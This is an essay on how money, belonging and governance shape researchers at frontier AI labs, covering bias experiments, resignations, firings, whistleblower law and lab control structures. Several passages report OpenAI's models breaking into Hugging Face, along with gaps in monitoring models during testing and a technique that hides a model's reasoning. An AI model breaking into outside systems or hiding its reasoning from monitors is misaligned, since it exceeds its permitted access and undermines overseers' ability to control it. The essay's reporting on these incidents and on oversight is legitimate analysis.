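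Comparing retention across companies helps a little. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that Anthropic had kept 80% of employees at the two-year mark, against 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If pay alone decided who stayed, Meta should have done much better, since it was making the enormous offers. But SignalFire's figures predate most of those offers, and Anthropic's staff already held shares that were gaining value fast. The comparison rules out the claim that pay alone decides who stays, but not the more plausible claim that people stay for the work and the prospect of a windfall makes them slower to leave.

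Some researchers have left despite the equity. Kokotajlo refused to promise silence to keep his OpenAI shares, though he expected at the time to lose them. Zarkesh left Anthropic after just under two years, shortly before the listing. If his first grant vested over the usual four years, he gave up more than half of it. These cases don't show how many others stay for the equity, because people who decide to wait another year for the money rarely say so.

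Resignation dates would be better evidence of whether equity keeps people in jobs they would otherwise quit. If it does, resignations should be rare just before a large block of shares vests and more common just after. The labs have the records to check this. Outsiders could try using the start and end dates that hundreds of employees post publicly, but they would also need to know each person's vesting schedule. A stock market listing is a weaker test. It makes leaving easier by letting employees sell shares they already own, but those who leave still forfeit any shares that haven't vested.

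Even strong evidence that money keeps researchers at the labs would not settle whether that is bad. A safety researcher who stays for her shares may still do good work. The harm comes if she also stays silent, or stops asking whether she should leave.

### Whether money changes what people believe

Psychologists and economists have studied this last possibility for decades, mostly outside AI. Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave pairs of students the documents from a real lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each privately guessed how much a judge had awarded, with a small bonus for accuracy, and then the two tried to settle. Both lost money if they settled late or not at all.

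Half the pairs learned which side they were on before they read the papers. In those pairs, the students playing the motorcyclist guessed about $18,600 higher on average than their opponents, and 28% of the pairs failed to settle. The other pairs learned their roles after reading. Their guesses differed by only about $6,900, and 6% failed to settle. Everyone had the same facts and the same reason to be accurate, so most of the bias seems to have arisen while people were reading. Lab employees are in a similar position to the pairs who learned their roles first, because they see much of the evidence after acquiring a stake in the answer.

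Training and experience don't remove the problem. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous pieces of accounting. Half imagined that the company under audit had hired them, and the rest imagined that a different company had. The first group were on average 30% more likely to find that the accounts followed the rules, even though no money changed hands.

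*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) tested how arguing for a side affects people's beliefs at international debating competitions, where organisers assign positions at random. Debaters' factual beliefs and confidence shifted towards the position they had to defend. The effect was smaller than in laboratory experiments, but it persisted after an hour of hearing the other side and under a tenfold increase in the reward for accuracy. AI lab employees are not randomly assigned to their employer, but many of them defend it to friends, recruits and critics for years.

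None of these experiments involved large sums of money. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) came closer by examining how 400 managers who packaged mortgages into investments before the 2008 financial crisis had bought and sold their own homes. If the managers had known that house prices were about to collapse, they should have sold, or at least avoided buying, in 2004 to 2006. On average they did neither, and some bought more. They apparently believed in the market that was making them rich. Their pay may not have caused this belief, since optimists may be more likely to enter the business. The same doubt applies to researchers at the labs.

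How far these findings apply to AI researchers depends on what the researchers are judging. Bias is stronger when the evidence is ambiguous and the correct answer arrives late or never. A researcher who wrongly claims that a model passes a test will soon be corrected, but she may never learn whether she was right that her company's work lowers the risk of catastrophe. The experiments therefore probably show the direction of bias in judgements about catastrophe, but not its size, so nobody can use the auditors' 30% to correct an employee's estimate of the chance of disaster.

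If money distorts judgement at the labs, it is more likely to distort employees' views on whether their own company should stop than their estimates of risk. Equity should tempt people to believe that AI is safe, yet Hubinger and many of his colleagues at Anthropic fear that it might kill everyone, which seems to count against a strong effect. But employees can hold that fear and still have no reason to sell their shares. Concluding that their company ought to stop would threaten the shares, and they can avoid that conclusion by believing that the company is the best one to handle the danger.

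The November delay shows that safety and share price don't always conflict. Anthropic's shares closed at around $105 on the day Amodei announced it, above their first-day close of $97.17. Investors may have liked the delay, ignored it or been reacting to something else. Employees who supported it didn't suffer an obvious loss, so their support is little evidence of whether they would accept a precaution that halved the price.

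Giving the money away doesn't remove the conflict of interest either. Anthropic matches employees' donations of equity. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* reports that those hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half their vested shares, and the company adds three for each one. Later hires can pledge a quarter, matched one for one. An early employee with $10 million in vested shares could pledge $5 million, and charities would receive $20 million including the match. Such a gift is much better evidence of generosity than an answer in an interview. But until the charities sell the shares, the value of the gift depends on the share price, so an employee who cares about the causes has an unselfish reason to want Anthropic to grow. The same is true of the founders' pledges to give away most of their wealth.

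Benson pointed out that someone who joined Anthropic in 2023 or 2024 may have a much larger stake than a more senior person who arrived in 2026. To test directly whether equity bends judgement, researchers could ask people in similar jobs but with very different stakes how they would respond to the same worrying test result. If those with larger stakes were consistently more willing to continue, equity might be the reason. But early hires may have had more faith in the company to begin with, so it would be better to compare people who joined a few months apart, before and after a jump in valuation.

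An easier remedy has some experimental support. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) reused the same lawsuit and asked some students to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. Only 4% of the pairs who did this failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. Carlsmith did something like this when he wrote out his objections to Anthropic before starting work there. A lab could require such a list from everyone who votes on a release, although people may be less honest when writing for their managers than for themselves.

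### Standing and belonging

Prestige and belonging are incentives even for a researcher who has no interest in money. Ngo thinks prestige shapes people's idea of where they can do good, but it also rewards them directly with invitations, admiring questions and early knowledge of what the next model can do. A researcher who leaves after 18 months keeps the shares that have vested, but loses access to unreleased models and internal discussions on the last day. For someone who already has $10 million, losing that access may matter more than losing the unvested shares.

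Belonging can also affect judgement directly. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, a student compared the lengths of lines in a group whose other members were secretly working for the experimenter. When the others all gave the same plainly wrong answer, the student went along with it about 37% of the time. People who judged the lines alone almost never made a mistake. When one other member answered correctly, the student's errors fell by about three-quarters.

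The pressure to conform is harder to resist and recognise for a lab researcher who doubts the company's plan than it was for Asch's students, who were disagreeing with strangers about something they could see. She is disagreeing with friends whose intelligence she respects, on a question where they could easily be right, and deferring to them may even be reasonable. Anthropic encourages a strong shared identity, and its careers page mentions the mission six times in describing the hiring process. The company also issues employees a special class of stock with no economic rights, which gives them a limited vote and perhaps a sense of membership.

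A strong group identity need not favour the company's commercial interests. At Anthropic, it may be easier to admit fearing extinction than to say that the fear is exaggerated, so an employee who wanted to fit in could overstate the danger. Asch's finding about a single ally is relevant here too. Colleagues' messages after Coxon resigned suggest that doubts about the company were already respectable there. It is less clear that an employee could as easily have said that the doubts were wrong, or that everyone should leave because of them.

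## What researchers can change by speaking up or leaving

A researcher who has come to doubt her company's plan can resign, argue for a change, or carry on and hope that things improve. The economist Albert Hirschman gave these responses their usual names in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving an organisation, and voice means trying to change it by complaining to managers or the public. Loyalty is the attachment that makes people slower to leave, and Hirschman thought it useful because it gives them a reason to speak up first.

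Managers take a complaint more seriously when the person making it could easily leave. But the people who care most about quality are often the first to go, and the organisation then loses its most persistent critics. Hirschman noticed that competition from lorries didn't improve Nigeria's railways, because the customers most likely to complain had already switched. He also described a trap that fits the AI labs well. Someone who leaves an organisation that endangers the public still has to live with the danger, so the worse the organisation gets, the more obliged she may feel to stay and prevent the worst.

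Scarce skills give researchers more power when they leave, because the company can't easily replace them, and when they speak up, because managers know this. They also make researchers' loyalty more valuable to the company, which will offer money and freedom to keep it. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported that the most sought-after AI researchers get favourable vesting schedules and mostly loose rules about what they may post online. An unnamed OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep such people.

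Not everyone at a lab has this leverage. Safety teams attract far more applicants than they can hire, while few people know how to train the largest models, so a safety researcher who threatens to resign may worry managers less than a capabilities researcher would. Leverage also depends on how many people leave. Suppose 30 specialists work on a training run that could lose five of them without missing its date. The first five resignations wouldn't delay it, and if each specialist would leave only with five others, everyone waits and nobody leaves. OpenAI's staff avoided this problem in November 2023 by threatening together to quit over Altman's dismissal as chief executive, though they wanted him reinstated and weren't trying to restrain the company's leadership.

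### Letters, coalitions and state laws

Researchers' early complaints were mostly about the freedom to complain. OpenAI required Kokotajlo to promise never to disparage the company, and he refused. By refusing, he risked losing vested shares that Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) valued at nearly $2 million in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI withdrew the requirement in May 2024, after journalists reported it.

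In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and that whistleblower laws were little help because the dangers they feared weren't yet illegal. They asked the labs to give up non-disparagement terms, to set up anonymous channels to boards and regulators, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. The letter can't have caused OpenAI to relax its exit terms, because OpenAI had already done so, and Kokotajlo's refusal and the press coverage probably contributed more.

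Two years later, a much larger group of employees from the leading labs signed a more cautious statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It was published on 28 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they weren't yet asking any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told her that they didn't want a pause.

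akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories on the day of publication. It had 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, and the total later reached 1,386. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, its chief research officer, and Meta's chief scientist. Their signatures came close to a company endorsement, but they also make the letter a poor test of what staff can force on unwilling managers. The signatories were asking Washington for help, and no lab had to give anything up.

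The list is also some evidence of self-censorship. On that first day 267 people, nearly a quarter, signed anonymously, although several of their leaders had signed by name. They may have feared their managers, but they may equally have wanted to avoid online abuse or awkward questions from a future employer.

In September, Pamela Mishkin, the former OpenAI economist, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". She invited those who stayed in their jobs to consider how to use their leverage, according to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times. The coalition might solve the problem of the 30 specialists, which letters can't solve because signing one doesn't commit anyone to act. Its members could promise, for example, to refuse a task once enough colleagues had made the same promise. This would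 be a far greater commitment than signing a statement their chief executive had also signed.

Staff may have had more effect on OpenAI's politics. Curi reported that the company had moved from resisting state regulation towards working with lawmakers. It backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an independent auditing bill in California. Employees told her they had helped bring this about. Greg Brockman also dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised.

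The company's new positions are public, but the claim that staff brought them about comes from people Curi doesn't name, and campaigners tend to credit their campaign when they get what they wanted. OpenAI's spokesperson said that what the company saw in its own technology ultimately drove its policies, but a company that had given in to its staff would say the same. Other unnamed sources told Curi that executives were reacting to political backlash and safety incidents, and were trying to shape rules they now thought inevitable. The cancelled gift is somewhat better evidence of staff influence, because the researchers had objected to that particular group before Brockman changed his mind, though the order of events doesn't prove that they persuaded him.

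Some people in Washington think the researchers' influence is real and dislike it. Sources told Curi that policymakers were frustrated with labs that switch between opposing and supporting a proposal. One person close to the administration said researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that the company was no longer a leader on policy. A White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner. Both spoke anonymously, and the first may simply have preferred OpenAI when it resisted regulation.

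The complaint still has merit, because officials can't rely on a chief executive's promises if the lab's scientists can undo an agreement by threatening to leave. Researchers reportedly complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon earlier in 2026. But the power to leave could also make some promises more reliable. Many of the labs' scientists want a way to pace AI development, so a lab that broke a pacing agreement might have trouble keeping them.

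### Resignations

Two researchers resigned within days of each other in February 2026. One of them, Zoë Hitzig, left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT and explained why in the New York Times. According to Scripps News, she called users' conversations with ChatGPT, in which they confide medical fears and relationship troubles, an "archive of human candor". She argued that an advertising business built on this archive could give OpenAI an incentive to influence users in ways that nobody yet knows how to understand or prevent.

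Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic wrote that "the world is in peril" and that it was hard to make sure an organisation's principles truly guided its actions. Later that month, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. His warning didn't prevent that, although the timing doesn't show that he knew it was coming. Sharma and Hitzig both gained a large audience by leaving, but gave up the chance to argue with their colleagues before the next decision.

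Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September drew far more attention. Revkin (2026) reproduced his post in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*. Coxon thought many people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed the stakes, while people at Anthropic had but were "locked in a race to get there first". If he is right, a persuasive colleague might change minds at OpenAI but would achieve less at Anthropic, where people already accept that the danger is real and think their rivals leave them no choice.

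Coxon asked other researchers whether they should keep working without objecting because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. He didn't tell them to quit, but he used his own departure to encourage them to speak up. He was optimistic that labs in the United States could now agree to slow down, since the Hugging Face attack had frightened them. He thought preventing a global race might require something as drastic as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

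Resignations like this are fairly common, but senior people who stayed at Anthropic don't usually agree with them in public. Hubinger publicly agreed with this one the same day. According to Financial Express (2026), he then clarified that he thought the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which was happening faster than the company had expected.

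Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, also replied, writing in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He said that developers had no reliable way to align AI, only methods for nudging it towards better behaviour. A company can hardly dismiss the people who run its own safety teams as disgruntled or out of touch, as it can a former employee.

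The New York Times quoted private chats in which one Anthropic employee wrote, "Jacob took the group chat public," and called that a good thing. The doubts were evidently there before he left, but he let each doubter know how many others there were, which made speaking up less risky. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that week that AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. Six people told the newspaper that some workers were pressing top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed.

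It is much harder to say what the companies did because of him. Within days of his resignation, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside rival labs, according to two people at the meeting, and Amodei published his essay on pacing. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models later in September, and Anthropic delayed its next training run at the end of November. But before he resigned, both labs had already paused some training while they investigated their models' break-ins, and Amodei had signed the July letter. Yet on 28 August OpenAI had also started training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

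The clearest effect of Coxon's resignation was the replies from Hubinger and Marks, who were answering him directly. He probably also influenced when Altman and Amodei spoke, because employees were confronting executives about the subject that week. But Amodei gave other reasons for his essay and may well have been drafting it before Coxon left. The security incidents better explain the later pauses, since they would have alarmed the companies whether or not anyone had resigned.

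Coxon may have had more influence on politicians. After he and his colleagues spoke out, members of Congress from both parties called for investigations, and Ro Khanna, a Democratic representative from California, described the episode as a wake-up call. Government action would matter a great deal to lab staff who want a slowdown, because persuading their employers isn't enough to get one. Two people told the New York Times that the companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed among themselves to take a break.

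### When the company says no

Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. The account comes from a letter that 20 House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent to Altman on 29 October, citing the New York Times. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, described the letter and also reported that when OpenAI tested its new monitors on a replay of the breach, they raised the alarm more than 30 hours ahead. Engineers who know how an attack unfolded can build a monitor to catch it, so the replay overstates the new system's ability. Still, the result suggests that the two employees had identified a weakness the company could have reduced.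 This was a hard test of speaking up inside a lab, because taking the employees' advice might have delayed a product, and they failed to persuade the executives.

The Democrats were writing mainly about Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, the safety researchers OpenAI had fired four weeks earlier. On 2 October, The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) reported the company's explanation that an investigation had found they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The fullest account is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report.

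On 1 September the technology news site The Information claimed that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began investigating the leak. Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, as the suspected leaker. OpenAI's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and saw that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later the company called them into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

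All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. Balesni had been promoting an agreement among companies not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. He says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets first. Korbak's job included working with METR on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help. OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says that she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, that she opened one sensitive message by mistake, and that she reported it immediately.

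After the three researchers published an open letter about their dismissal, OpenAI's research leaders wrote on 9 October that there had been a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything the letter described. Financial Express reproduced their note in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The leaders didn't say what the breach was, explaining that they generally keep employment matters private. A spokeswoman later told the Wall Street Journal that the company had no problem with Wang's access itself, and that the use of Signal was unapproved but not the only reason for the firings.

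Outsiders can't tell from this who is right, and both sides could be partly right. OpenAI has good commercial reasons to guard its model designs, but a company can also enforce a genuine rule mainly against people it finds troublesome. It would help to know whether OpenAI has punished other employees for messaging outside researchers on Signal. Korbak says disappearing messages are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. In one similar case, OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak, and he said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outsiders, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

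Scarce skills didn't protect Balesni, Korbak and Wang, whom OpenAI dismissed in one afternoon. Balesni and Korbak had led a paper on monitoring models' reasoning, with co-authors who included leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Losing a respected researcher hurts a lab, but managers may think that keeping one they suspect of leaking designs would hurt it more.

Korbak said afterwards that former colleagues were afraid to talk to outside organisations or to raise safety concerns. Some self-censorship at the labs long predates the firings. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for regulation, said that people had long kept quiet because they feared seeming alarmist or extreme. A lab can do little about that fear, but it can tell its employees what they may share and with whom. Employees who have to guess the limits may stay silent about things the company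 would have let them discuss.

The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. A research leader told staff that the company strongly agreed with the recommendations in their letter. thezvi noted that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it, and thought that clear and good rules would be an early test of whether it did. Anthropic has set at least one such rule for the METR evaluators it admits. Its employees should share information with them, except on certain subjects, including the design of its models.

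### What the law protects

American law often gives some protection to an employee who reports that her employer has broken the law, but usually much less to one who reports that a legal project could kill people. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face breach and warned a government body about it. It is unclear whether the law would have protected that person from being fired.

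| Law or bill | Who can use it | What they can report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 | Most federal civil servants | Breaches of law, and substantial and specific dangers to the public | In force |
| Most state laws | Private employees | Breaches of law | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Dangers that could kill or injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage | In force |
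| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | AI security flaws, breaches of federal law, and failures to respond to specific dangers | Pending on 5 November 2026 |

New York is an exception among the states because its law doesn't require an employee to point to a breach. California's SB 53 applies specifically to frontier developers, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments had narrowed which employees it covers. It protects only staff with responsibility for risk, which could exclude someone like Coxon, who trained models and had no formal safety role. The damage threshold is also a problem, because an employee may have good evidence that a model behaves dangerously without being able to show that more than 50 people could die.

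The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would remove much of this difficulty. An employee would only need to reasonably believe there was a flaw or violation, and the company couldn't use an agreement signed in advance to force the dispute into private arbitration. She would have six years to bring a claim, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill offers no financial reward for reporting. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025. He and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026, and in late September Grassley tried unsuccessfully to pass the Act by unanimous consent. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

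At least one lab, Anthropic, has proposed requiring the largest developers to protect whistleblowers. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes an early draft of a federal bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. The draft would also override some state AI laws, though the ones named cover risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

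Even a strong law might not have helped Balesni, Korbak and Wang. OpenAI accused them of mishandling information in their dealings with an outside researcher, and whistleblower laws mainly protect people who go to officials or their own managers. The company also denies that their safety concerns influenced its decision. In January 2026 it fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch, saying she had sexually discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues think that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation, because the company holds most of the evidence.

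Congress could obtain some of that evidence. Casar and his colleagues asked OpenAI what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified firing them, but as minority members they could only request an answer. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Their committees will therefore be able to issue subpoenas from January.

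## Who controls the labs

Researchers who object to a company's plans are trying to influence whoever can change those plans, but at a frontier lab it is often hard to tell who that is. Corporate control means the ability to decide what a company does, including removing the people who run it, but people use "control" for four different things.

Shareholders own part of the company and gain when its value rises. Shares usually carry votes, but some carry many and others none. Shareholders use their votes mainly to elect the board, which appoints and dismisses the chief executive. The right to choose the board therefore matters more than most other rights. A person or supplier with no formal power may still get their way because the company can't do without them.

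A small number of shares can carry many votes. Suppose a company has 1,000 shares. The founder holds 100, with ten votes each, and investors hold the other 900, with one vote each. She owns 10% of the company but has 1,000 of the 1,900 votes, about 53%, so she can elect the whole board. If the company then sells 200 more one-vote shares to others, she has 1,000 of 2,100 votes, about 48%, and the other shareholders can outvote her if they vote together.

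### Labs inside larger companies

In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg owned about 13% of Meta's shares but had about 61% of the votes, so nobody can dismiss him as chairman and chief executive without his consent.

Founders often defend such arrangements as protection against investors who care only about short-term profits, but investors sometimes want more caution than the founder does. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who tried to raise the issue at annual meetings.

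Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns all of Google DeepMind. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a little over half of Alphabet's votes but only around a tenth of its shares. Neither runs the company. Its chief executive is Sundar Pichai, and Demis Hassabis, who heads DeepMind, reports to him. Hassabis may be very hard to replace, but Google owns the models and the computers. DeepMind's founders spent years asking for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had turned down their proposal for a separate legal structure like a nonprofit's.

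Musk merged xAI into SpaceX in February 2026. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June, but Musk kept most of the votes. xAI had started in 2023 as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may pursue a public purpose as well as profit. The public learned from a CNBC report in August 2025 that xAI had given up this status more than a year earlier, by May 2024.

At these three companies, one or two founders can outvote everyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to give the final say to people with no financial stake.

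### November 2023

In 2023 a nonprofit board of six controlled OpenAI, including the capped-profit company that employed its staff. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board and could not vote on its members. OpenAI had warned its investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Altman had a board seat but no direct stake in the company.

On Friday 17 November, four of OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, and gave staff and the public almost no detail. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day.

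The directors had the legal power to remove Altman. WilmerHale, a law firm that later investigated for OpenAI, found that they had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. According to OpenAI's March 2024 account of the findings, the directors acted because trust had broken down, not because they were concerned about product safety or the company's finances.

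Investors couldn't reverse the decision, but they could put heavy pressure on the board. On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group there, and it offered to hire OpenAI's staff at matching pay. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed too, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. By late Tuesday OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo remained on the board.

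The staff had money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, had been preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation earlier that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead in early 2024, after he returned.

Some observers concluded that the staff were loyal to Altman, others that they were protecting their windfall. Toner said instead, on a podcast in May 2024, that employees had heard the only possibilities were Altman's immediate return or the company's destruction, and that some feared he would retaliate against anyone who had not supported him. Business Insider reported that some staff had felt pressure from colleagues to sign, and that few wanted to work for Microsoft.

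The letter doesn't show why employees backed Altman, because an admirer of his, an employee expecting $3 million and one afraid of losing her job would all have signed it. Microsoft's offer of equally paid jobs makes the letter weaker evidence of loyalty, since signers risked little by threatening to leave. The offer also weakens the case for pure self-interest, although Microsoft's announcement was much less certain than a sale that was nearly ready. Sutskever's change of mind fits fear of collapse best. He had just voted to remove Altman, and said he had never meant to harm OpenAI and wanted to reunite it. It would help to know whether employees with the most to sell signed sooner than recent hires with little.

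Altman had no special votes and couldn't choose the board, but he and his staff were indispensable. The directors could in principle have accepted the company's collapse. Toner reportedly told executives that this might be consistent with the mission, which was to benefit humanity, not to preserve OpenAI. But if the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have carried on with much the same research at a company with no such mission, so letting OpenAI collapse wouldn't have stopped the work.

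### OpenAI's foundation and Musk's lawsuit

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the nonprofit would own shares in the business but no longer control it. Former employees, legal scholars and others asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, to block the change. In May 2025, after discussions with both officials, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control.

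OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and the right to more shares if the company's value rises enough. Microsoft had about 27%, and employees and other investors had the remaining 47%. The Foundation alone appoints the Group's directors and can remove them, and it keeps these powers even if the Group issues new shares that reduce the Foundation's percentage.

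Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, attached conditions. The Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide safety and security issues. The Foundation's safety and security committee can require the company to halt a model's release. The committee's chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the Group's.

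This gives the committee more formal power over releases than most safety teams have. Critics doubt that the Foundation would use its powers, because most of its directors also sit on the Group's board and would be overruling themselves. Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the nonprofit's control illusory. Toner and McCauley had argued in The Economist in May 2024 that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives.

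Critics also objected that OpenAI had removed the cap on investors' returns. Under that cap, any profit beyond a fixed multiple of what investors had put in would have gone to the nonprofit. If AI became as valuable as OpenAI's leaders expected, the nonprofit would have received most of the gains.

OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, answered that the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, was still in control and now had a direct path to major resources. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at the time. That would pay for a great deal of charity, but it also gives the Foundation's directors a reason to hesitate before stopping a profitable model, because doing so would reduce the value of its endowment.

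Musk, who had helped found and fund OpenAI, tried to have a court undo the change. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had broken a promise to keep OpenAI a charity. OpenAI replied that Musk had wanted control for himself, and published emails from 2017, when the founders were discussing a for-profit company. In one, Sutskever warned Musk that the proposed terms could give him "unilateral absolute control" over AGI.

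The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. In May an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding. The result left Altman in his job and the Foundation's powers intact. Because the case was decided on timing, it did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is also a Delaware public benefit corporation. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that this form allows directors to weigh shareholders' returns against a public mission and the interests of people the company affects. Directors have a great deal of discretion, and only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue them for striking the wrong balance, so most of the people the mission is meant to benefit cannot enforce it.

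Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has seats for five trustees. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic says it designed the arrangement to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, a number that grew in stages to four of the seven.

Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes until 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. They gained extra votes with the November listing, for which Anthropic created five classes of shares. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) describes most of the classes, based on the prospectus, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* covers the employees' class.

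| Class | Main holders | Share in profits and value | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | No | 50.1% on general shareholder matters |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects most of the board |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
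| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Limited matters only |

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists Class A holdings for the founders that add up to about 1.7 billion shares. That is roughly 13% of the company, based on the $1.1 trillion value of the shares outstanding at the offer price, as reported in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The Class F share guarantees the founders a majority of the votes however much stock they own. They keep that majority even if the company issues more stock, whereas a founder with ten votes a share could lose it.

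Anthropic's reason for this design is that each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and with ordinary high-vote shares they would usually give up the votes too. Lichtenberg calculated that a founder could give away 98% and keep an equal say over Class F. According to The Straits Times, the prospectus describes the seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", which may be true but is the company's judgement of its own founders.

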